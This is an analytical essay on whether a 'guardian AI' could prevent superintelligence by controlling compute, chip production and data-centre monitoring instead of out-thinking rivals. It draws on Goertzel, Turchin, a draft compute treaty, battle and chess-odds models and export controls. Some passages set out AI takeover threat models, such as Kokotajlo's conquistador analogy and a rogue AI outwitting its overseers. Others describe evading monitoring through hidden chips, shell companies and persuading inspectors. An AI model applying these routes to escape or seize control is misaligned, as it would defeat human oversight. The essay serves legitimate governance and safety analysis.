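# Control of compute and chokepoints as a substitute for superior guardian intelligence

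## The idea of a guardian that controls resources instead of out-thinking rivals

A guardian AI is a proposed AI whose task would be to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence, meaning an AI so far beyond human ability that people could no longer control it. No such system exists. The main reason for wanting one is to gain time to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Nobody yet knows how, and a guardian could hold back the people who would build a superintelligence anyway.

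The guardian as originally proposed relies on being smarter than everyone it watches, which makes it uncomfortably similar to what it is supposed to prevent. An alternative is for it to control the physical resources that AI development needs. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and very few companies can make the chips. A guardian that controlled these supplies and monitored the buildings that house the chips might be able to stop rivals, whether people or AI systems, from building what it is meant to prevent, without having to out-think them.

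### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a machine that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence they would want. Its general intelligence would be somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide online and physical surveillance, command a large force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems.

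The Nanny's goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), leaves open whether the Nanny should only delay the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence past human understanding, or prevent it forever.

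He thinks it is impracticable to halt technology, expects destruction to become cheaper and easier, and doubts that human institutions can keep watch. His case for a Nanny rests on the claim that it is a much easier engineering problem than a vastly superhuman AI that keeps good values while it rewrites itself. But according to GreaterWrong's short reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that a safe superintelligence poses.

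One objection Goertzel collected is that if someone creates a technology smarter than the Nanny, the Nanny might not recognize it in time. He replies that the Nanny is significantly smarter than people, and compares it to a bright, friendly person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps.

This answer is reasonable for unaided human rivals. The supervisor doesn't need to know what the chimps are planning, because they can't plan anything it wouldn't understand. But the answer depends entirely on the gap in intelligence, which isn't guaranteed to last. A rival project may have AI systems of its own, and the Nanny has a built-in reluctance to make itself smarter, a limitation Goertzel knowingly accepts. He also concedes, while answering a different objection, that his reasoning about the Nanny's behavior could fail if someone got past its defenses and built an AI of comparable power.

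If the guardian is no smarter than its rivals, the reply about the chimps no longer applies. Only the surveillance and the robots remain of the design, and he never considers in his essay how much those could do by themselves.

### Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin deliberately gives up the guardian's lead in intelligence. He regards Goertzel's machine as still superintelligent, and a superintelligent guardian brings back every control problem it was meant to postpone. His replacement uses narrow AI, which performs well in particular fields but lacks general problem-solving ability. It would rely instead on large amounts of data and the resources of the state behind it.

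Turchin's favorite precedent is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It generated and tested guesses about the cipher, and although it had no understanding of the war, it let one side read the other's secrets. Turchin calls this kind of superiority informational dominance, and he thinks it is the most promising route to a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to take control of the world. He thinks it is most likely to arise in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, with the United States and China as the main candidates.

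The plan has four steps. First, the state gains an advantage and knows that it has one. Second, it uses the advantage to take over. Third, it sets up a worldwide surveillance system called AI Police to identify people and organizations doing forbidden AI research, with monitoring tools in every research center capable of such work. The AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps in coverage. Fourth, the state bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

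Turchin says he does not recommend this. It amounts to starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only a superintelligence could guarantee, and he expects any such advantage to be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year. A state that tried it could start a world war if it had misjudged its lead, and could become a permanent tyranny even if it hadn't. He would prefer a peaceful international committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks even the committee would need AI Police.

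People who want a less intelligent guardian do so mostly because they think it would be easier to make safe. Turchin borrows an argument from the writer Alex Mennen that if an AI does not go through rapid self-improvement, people can monitor its goals more easily, and its interpretation of those goals should differ less from theirs. A weaker system is also easier to confine and more likely to fail if it attempts a takeover. These arguments rest on plausibility, and nobody has tested them on a system with worldwide powers. They also leave open a dilemma that Turchin raises: a regime that refuses to use more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, while one that adopts it faces the control problem again.

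Part of his account is dated. He wrote when narrow systems were advancing and general ones lagged behind, whereas anyone building a guardian now would probably start from a general-purpose model. But the claim that position and information can substitute for intelligence doesn't depend on the guardian being narrow. The more serious weakness is the assumption that there would be "no blind spots", since achieving that is the hardest part of the job. AI Police that watches people and laboratories has to recognize dangerous research, and a guardian of modest intelligence may be bad at that, though hardware is easier to recognize.

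### Compute and how to count it

Compute is computing power. The word can mean either a speed, in operations per second, or the total number of operations a job uses. Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model performs well. The arithmetic this takes is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses.

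For speed, the usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip. It performs about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work, so close to 10¹⁵. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, amounts of computing speed equal to one H100. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the share of peak speed that they actually deliver is their utilization. That gives a simple formula:

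total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilization for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s under the same conditions perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 625 times less.

A guardian can use this formula without understanding its rivals' ideas. If it knows how many chips lie outside its view, it knows roughly the largest training run that anyone could carry out in secret in a given time. But the formula leaves out algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields. Efficiency rises as methods improve, so the capability possible under a fixed cap on FLOP rises too.

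### An agreement that works through hardware

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete plan for this kind of control. It is a draft treaty between states, with commentary on each article, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with the danger of extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would handle daily inspection and record-keeping. The treaty includes no AI guardian, but the technical body's duties are close to those a guardian would have.

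The draft sets compute thresholds above which a training run is subject to monitoring or a ban. The table adds the time two groups of chips would need to reach each threshold, calculated with the formula above at 40% utilization.

| Threshold | Rule for runs above it | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | 6 months | 7 hours |
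| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favorable to the violator, with a faster 8-bit number format and 50% utilization, and estimate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. Either way, the ban is strict by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Older models have a separate limit because many have open weights, meaning their developers have published the numbers that make up the model for anyone to run or modify. Nobody can recall those copies, but a ban can still cover large-scale retraining.

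Anyone planning a training run between the lowest and highest thresholds would have to hand over the training code, give access to the data and estimate the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

The draft also regulates where chips are kept, because these limits would have little effect if chips could be anywhere. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Chips count as a group if they share a site, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on a job over a network. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to find all such groups in their territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary,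 and submit a register of chip types, quantities, locations and, where possible, serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

The threshold of sixteen H100s is a compromise. Few private individuals own that many, and a banned training run on them would take years. By the same formula, a hundred H100s would complete it in under ten months.

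The draft covers research too, because better methods would let a rival do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training more capable general-purpose AI or training it more efficiently, on ways to train across scattered sites that escape monitoring, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Some of this research would continue under supervision and some would stop. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

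For a guardian without superior intelligence, the most useful feature of this scheme is that it requires little judgment. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. The draft treats any unauthorized development over the limits as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer says about it. An inspector who knows how many chips a project used and for how long can apply that rule without understanding the project's science. The research limits require more judgment, because someone has to decide which new ideas are dangerous.

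Using an AI as the inspector raises two difficulties. First, the training limits would also apply to the guardian. Unless the technical body granted an exemption, its makers could not train a successor above 10²⁴ FLOP or retrain the existing system above 10²³. This would fix its abilities about as firmly as the inhibitions in Goertzel's design. Second, the draft concentrates on training and leaves people fairly free to keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Much stronger models have appeared since. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that an AI able to automate a large part of AI research would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive.

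### Three tasks

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined what this agreement and seven other proposals must each achieve to work. Their principle is that any computing capacity sufficient to break the rules must be under control. They divide the task of controlling it according to where the chips are.

New chips have to go only to monitored facilities. This requires tracking each chip from the factory to its installation and refusing to sell to buyers outside the system. It depends on chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain controlled by so few actors that they can deny access to everyone else.

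The monitored compute consists of the chips already in those facilities, and the guardian's task is to keep anyone from using them for a forbidden run. It can watch for such a run with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and checks on the chips. If it still can't rule out a forbidden run, it can cut the power.

The guardian also has to find hidden capacity, the chips and data centers outside its monitoring. It succeeds if no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the guardian to fail at this task first as the facilities that matter get smaller.

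The size of the hidden sites a guardian must find depends on how much training compute is dangerous, and the proposals disagree widely about that. Four of the eight set a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would cross the lower limit in three days and the higher one in about eight years. A guardian enforcing the higher limit could therefore miss such a site for a long time before the limit was crossed, but one enforcing the lower limit would be too late if it took a week to find the site.

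The tasks also depend on one another. If the guardian tracks new chips without fail, it has to search for hidden capacity only once, when control begins, because no new chips can reach the hidden sites afterwards. Any chips it misses in that search stay outside its control, and checking the declared facilities will not reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not cover what the guardian does about a rival project after finding it.

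## How far resources can make up for lesser intelligence

A guardian that controls chips and buildings uses resources to make up for lesser intelligence. How well this works depends on the kind of contest. In an open fight, each side knows where the other is, and the stronger side wins. In a search, the guardian has to find rivals that are hiding. In a race, a rival with few resources tries to improve quickly enough to overcome the guardian's lead. In practice, stopping a rival project could involve all three.

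### An open fight

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for a battle between two forces armed with long-range guns. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the guardian has G units and the rival has R. Each guardian unit destroys g enemy units per hour, and each rival unit destroys r. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

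dG/dt = −rR  and  dR/dt = −gG

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that gG² − rR² stays constant for the whole battle. The side with the larger term at the start therefore wins. This is Lanchester's square law:

strength = quality × number²

A side's strength grows with the square of its numbers because extra units add firepower and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets. Suppose the guardian has 2,000 units and the rival has 1,000 that are each three times as effective. The guardian's strength is 1 × 2,000², or 4 million, and the rival's is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million. The guardian wins with 1,000 units left. A rival outnumbered ten to one would need units a hundred times as effective to break even.

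The law assumes that every unit can always find an enemy to shoot at, that all units fight at once, and that nobody receives reinforcements. A clever opponent will try to break the first two assumptions. If the rival in the example can fight the guardian's force as two separate groups of 1,000, it beats the first with 816 units left and the second with 577 left.

Hiding also helps, because a force that can't see its targets has to fire into the whole area where they might be. Its strength then rises only in proportion to its numbers and falls as the enemy spreads out. Under this linear law the example becomes 2,000 against 3,000, and the rival wins. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a modest increase in numbers easily offsets lesser skill under the square law but not under the linear one. Deitchman applied such equations to guerrilla war in *A Lanchester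 Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). He found that attacking guerrillas could defeat regular troops who had more men and better weapons, and that the high ratio of defenders needed to hold them off was extremely hard to reduce.

Terrain matters for the same reason. Lymbery and colleagues tested this in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), using simulated battles in a game and then real ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants when the ground was complex. Lymbery's explanation, in CSIRO's *Ant wars*, is that large armies win by surrounding their enemies, which is harder in tunnels and alleyways.

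Real battles fit the square law poorly. MacKay reports that attempts to fit a more general equation have produced an enormous variety of exponents. One analysis of many battles suggests values that give an exponent of about 0.7 on numbers, compared with 2 in the square law, so doubling a force multiplies its strength by only 1.6. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also notes that the equations determine the winner in advance, while actual wars are often unpredictable. Size has drawbacks too. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reports that larger animal groups usually win their conflicts, but vervet monkey groups that were more spread out won less often.

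The square law is therefore a best case for the guardian. It comes closest to applying when the guardian already knows where the rival's machines are and can direct all its force at them.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess gives cleaner data on how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing, a handicap known as odds. Elo ratings measure skill, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the possible points. Typical International Masters are rated around 2400, and the world's best players are above 2700.

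In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal described playing Stockfish, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. Titotal's own rating is about 1100, which makes the nominal chance of winning an even game about one in a million. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won about 90% of the games, and with two bishops removed, about half. With only a rook removed, titotal played about 20 games before getting a draw and another 30 before winning one.

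Titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a player whose opponent starts without a queen has 39 points of material to the opponent's 30. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18. The player's advantage has grown from 30% to 50%, and the opponent has fewer pieces left for setting traps. Titotal concludes that a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

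But Stockfish isn't built to play from behind. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions made for odds games, which its developers train and test against programs that imitate human play. These versions look for positions where people make mistakes, so the same extra material helps a human opponent much less. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman (2025) reported three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Nakamura drew the match at queen odds, with about a minute per game, but in longer games he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

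The table also includes the final score that Blass (2025) quoted in the discussion thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and results from two of Leela Chess Zero's own reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The times are the human's starting allowance plus the seconds added for each move.

| Leela starts without | Human side | Human's time | Score, humans first | Source |
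|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 | Blass |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 | Blass |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 14.5–44.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Club and master players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen (human starts without a knight) | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |

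Several other grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong came out ahead. At full queen odds in fast games, a human now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even. That is more than 1,000 rating points above titotal, who easily beat Stockfish with the same handicap. Some of the difference may come from the time allowed, but much of it must come from Leela's training. A safety margin that a guardian worked out against one kind of opponent could be far too small against another.

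Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people may stop playing or choose a harder challenge once they start winning, and that they may hurry because Leela moves quickly. The Jerusalem games are better evidence, since the players were competing for prize money under conditions that ruled out cheating. Nobody there won with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. An extra rook leaves room for a few small errors, but Leela exploits them.

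Resources also take skill to use. Titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight in chess is worth around 1,000 rating points near International Master level, perhaps 600 at lower levels, and about 50 between eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident. A guardian would need to be fairly competent before its chips and inspectors helped it much.

Chess may overstate or understate how far resources can make up for lesser intelligence. Both players see the whole board, nobody can invent a new piece, and pieces don't change sides. Titotal accepts that in the real world, secrets, new technology and betrayal all favor the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the material imbalance could be far larger than a queen if the world's armed forces faced an AI that still depended on people for electricity. One of titotal's readers objected that this assumes people discover the rogue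 AI early, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

### Cortés and Pizarro

In the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the side with far fewer resources won. Daniel Kokotajlo used them in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts to argue that a small AI could take over the world with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an Aztec empire of several million people. He talked his way into the capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. After a revolt drove him out, he returned with allies and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, approached the emperor with a promise of peace, ambushed him and governed through him for months. Kokotajlo thinks Spanish weapons were better but not overwhelmingly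 so. He credits the rest of their success to strategy and diplomacy, in which the Spanish had experience from earlier conquests that their victims lacked.

Cortés's native allies complicate the claim that a few defeated many. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlán had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, while the defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. The Spanish were around 1% of the attackers. In numbers, it was a fairly even war between native states, and Cortés's achievement was to assemble one of the armies and end up in control of it.

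Disease is the other objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook chapter, credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for Cortés's capture of the capital. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir and helped start the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's native allies, and that it arrived only after Cortés had captured the emperor. He adds a third case, without any plague, in which Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more guns. Kokotajlo concedes that general chaos may have contributed to the conquests in the Americas. He is not a historian, and he presents the cases as suggestive rather than as proof.

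Even if the objections are right, the conquests are a warning for a guardian. The Aztec and Inca empires lost control of their resources before they ran out of them. Subject peoples changed sides, and because so much authority rested with one emperor, capturing him gave the Spanish a hold on everything he commanded. A guardian that controls chips is also vulnerable, because inspectors, factory managers and governments can be persuaded to betray it. The Incas later adapted. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but by then he could not retake the capital.

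### A search

A guardian searching for rival projects fails if even one escapes. Suppose there are 20 projects and the guardian has a 95% chance of catching each, independently of the others. Its chance of catching them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and on average one project gets through. To have a 95% chance of catching all 20, it would need about a 99.7% chance of catching each, which means missing only one in 390.

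Control of resources can improve these odds by reducing the number of projects. If a chip shortage means that only three groups can make a serious attempt, a guardian with the same 95% detection rate catches them all 86% of the time. If there are still 20 projects, a guardian with a 99% detection rate catches them all only 82% of the time. Preventing most projects can therefore help more than greatly improving surveillance.

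Scarcity also slows the remaining projects, which gives the guardian more chances to find them. If each monthly inspection has a 50% chance of finding a site, a project that needs one month goes undetected half the time, and one that needs five months about 3% of the time.

These calculations assume independence, which a clever rival would try to undermine. If a project has found a hiding method that the inspections can't detect, repeating them won't help. If all 20 projects use the same method, the guardian may catch all of them or none. Its chance of catching all 20 would then rise from 36% to 95%, but it would have a 5% chance of missing all 20. A missed project would still have to succeed in building something dangerous to cause a catastrophe.

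### A race

A lead in resources works differently against a rival that learns faster. As a simple model, suppose that each side's capability doubles at a steady rate and that the guardian starts ahead by some multiple. Then:

years until the rival catches up = log₂(lead) ÷ (rival's doublings per year − guardian's doublings per year)

A guardian with a thousandfold lead is about ten doublings ahead. If the rival doubles every six months and the guardian every year, the lead lasts ten years. If the guardian stands still, it lasts five. Making the lead ten times larger adds only 20 months to those five years, because the time gained grows with the logarithm of the lead. To stay ahead for the 200 years that Goertzel allowed his Nanny, a stationary guardian would need an initial lead of 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. Nobody expects such growth to continue for two centuries, but the calculation illustrates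 how little a head start can help over long periods.

The lead lasts indefinitely only if the guardian improves at least as fast as the rival. The worst case is a rival whose learning speeds up, as it might if its AI did the research. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, all the doublings, however many there are, fit within two and a half years, so no lead would last longer than that.

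Physical limits would interrupt such a process, and the guardian's best hope is to impose limits of its own. If it can stop a rival from improving, it doesn't need to improve faster than the rival. AI research needs experiments that use compute, so keeping a rival short of chips slows its research as well as its training runs. Better algorithms would still let the rival do more with the chips it has.

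### Buying intelligence with compute

Unlike extra soldiers or extra rooks in chess, extra compute can also increase the amount of thinking done. The owner of a trained model can use more compute to run it (called inference), either by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once.

The Leela games of 2025 show how much extra thinking time helps the weaker side. At rook odds, a human needed a rating of about 2909 to break even in games of 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, but only about 2321 at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. Over 60 moves, those limits give each player 5 minutes and 120 minutes respectively, so 24 times as much thinking time made up for nearly 600 points of skill, or roughly 130 points per doubling. This estimate is rough because the two groups of players were very different in strength. Awonder Liang's knight-odds match also suggests that extra time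 helps the weaker side. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his overall result as one win, seven draws and six losses. He lost six of the ten fastest games and none of the other four.

More computation helped the machine less reliably. Kaufman (2025) wrote in the Benjamin thread that Leela examined about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds but only 800 at queen odds, because deeper search had made it play worse in testing. The search assumed that the opponent would reply perfectly, so when it looked further ahead it rated every move as hopeless, and Leela stopped setting traps. After Leela did poorly on the first day against Benjamin, the developers raised the limit to 30,000, and its results against humans improved. Kaufman did not know why, and he agreed with Blass that a better search would weigh how likely the opponent was to make each reply. The developers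 have since changed the search, but the episode shows that extra compute can be useless or even harmful when the search relies on a wrong model of the opponent.

Running more copies of a model has a similar limit. If one copy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent copies will solve it, just as a rival's chance of getting past the guardian grows with repeated attempts. But someone still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, and if the problem requires an idea the model can't have, adding copies won't help.

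A ban on becoming smarter might still let a guardian use extra compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly limits training, so a guardian under its rules could still run more copies for longer. The makers of Goertzel's Nanny would have to decide whether a thousandfold increase in thinking time violated its inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. If the guardian may use compute freely, controlling the chips gives it an additional advantage, because it can do far more thinking than a rival with few chips.

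Greater resources help the guardian most with work that is too large for people to do but requires no brilliance in any single part, such as comparing millions of shipping records or watching every known data center at once. They help least when the rival's plan depends on an idea beyond the guardian's understanding.

### The foresight test

The important difference among the guardian's possible controls is that some work whatever the rival thinks of, while others work only if the guardian foresees it. If a chip was never manufactured, the rival can't run any program on it, however ingenious. Cutting the electricity to a building stops every computation that depends on that supply, including kinds the guardian has never heard of. But a list of forbidden training techniques covers only the techniques somebody thought to put on it, and a monitor trained to recognize the power use of known training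 runs may miss a new kind.

Most controls fall between these examples, because even a purely physical barrier depends on assumptions about what the rival needs. Refusing to sell chips works only against plans that require those chips, and cutting the power works only on buildings the guardian has found. A person also has to refuse the sale or cut the power, and a rival that can't get past the barrier may be able to influence that person.

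## Controlling the production of AI chips

Stopping chip production depends less on guessing what a rival will think of than the guardian's other possible controls do. Making advanced AI chips also involves stages that only one to three companies have fully mastered, so the guardian would have few places to watch and few people to persuade.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data, and a base layer with very dense wiring connects the two.

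Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very small features. A laser makes this light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors guide it through a vacuum because air and glass absorb it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It shipped its first test versions in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019.

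China is trying to replace ASML. The start-up Langdao Silex recently presented a prototype EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gave its power as 15 watts, while commercial machines use several hundred. Langdao Silex promises a commercial version in three to five years, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

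A state can hide the development of an EUV lithography machine for a while. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced light but no working chips. Supplying a chip industry would take dozens of reliable machines and a network of parts makers, which would be much harder to hide.

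In the next stage, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia and most other designers of leading AI chips. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It uses an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC, and won't get much beyond its current class of manufacturing process before 2030.

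Defects widen the gap. If they occur at random, the proportion of dies that work, called the yield, falls exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the 137 mm² phone chips made by a process work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies, about the largest size possible, would work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yields as below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. A secret plant with second-rate tools would probably throw away most of its large dies.

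Such a plant would also be hard to keep secret. An advanced logic plant costs billions of dollars, employs thousands of people, uses as much electricity as a town, and needs constant deliveries of chemicals and spare parts. A government could more easily mislead outsiders about what a known plant makes. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee in favor of stricter controls, refers to dozens of Chinese plants that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

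HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another, which lets data reach the logic dies much faster. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The Chinese company CXMT is starting to produce it in quantity, and Epoch AI estimates that China's memory technology is two generations behind. A new memory plant would be about as conspicuous as a logic plant, but a memory maker may not need one, because it can switch existing production from ordinary memory to HBM. Analysts expect CXMT to raise the share of its wafers used for HBM from 9% in 2026 to more than 30% by 2030.

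Advanced packaging, the last stage, joins the logic dies and memory. TSMC leads here too, but Chinese firms have decades of packaging experience and can still buy many of the tools they need. This makes packaging the easiest stage to replace and probably the easiest to hide. A hidden packaging plant would still need logic dies and memory from somewhere else.

### Halting the plants

A guardian could halt production completely or let it continue only for approved customers. After a complete halt, new chips would still appear until the factories finished the wafers already in progress. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so the guardian would have to seize the unfinished wafers to end the supply sooner. The guardian would only have to check that the factories had stopped, and factories of that size can't easily run unnoticed. It wouldn't need to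 know who its rivals were or how they planned to train their models.

Selective production requires more intelligence than a complete halt, because the manufacturer has to identify customers who may lie. The United States has barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million Huawei logic dies for shell companies after the restrictions began. TSMC says it followed all the rules. If so, it was deceived about who the customer was.

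The plants that make AI chips are not all under one authority. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together shut down most of the world's production, but the Chinese companies SMIC and CXMT would continue. A halt to EUV production would not be enough either. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, which companies used to train many of the leading models of the early 2020s, without EUV machines. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a rival could make up the difference with more chips, time and electricity. A guardian would therefore need either China's agreement or a way to force it to comply.

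Halting production would also be expensive. The same factories make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment, and stopping only AI chips would require someone to inspect designs and decide which ones qualify. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. China would therefore have more to lose from a general halt, and perhaps more reason to resist one.

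### Export controls on China

The closest thing to a real test is the export controls the United States has imposed on China since October 2022. They are much weaker than a halt, since production continues and they target one country. They are also meant to keep China behind rather than to keep everyone below a fixed limit.

The first rules restricted chips based on how fast they did arithmetic and exchanged data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost as fast at arithmetic but had slower links. The US government closed that loophole a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had plenty of memory bandwidth, making it good at running trained models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Nvidia could sell these chips legally because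 the rules covered only the features regulators had thought to measure.

The US government has also changed its policy several times. According to Feith, it allowed sales of the H20 to China again in July 2025 and approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in December. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a rule under which officials have, since January 2026, reviewed applications to sell chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Feith says China had received no H200s by April, possibly because its own government was holding out. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. A guardian that relied on governments to maintain the chokepoint could lose years of progress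 because of one such decision.

Estimates of China's share of world compute depend on what they include. Using customs records and domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world total.

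| Source of China's compute | ChinaTalk's estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

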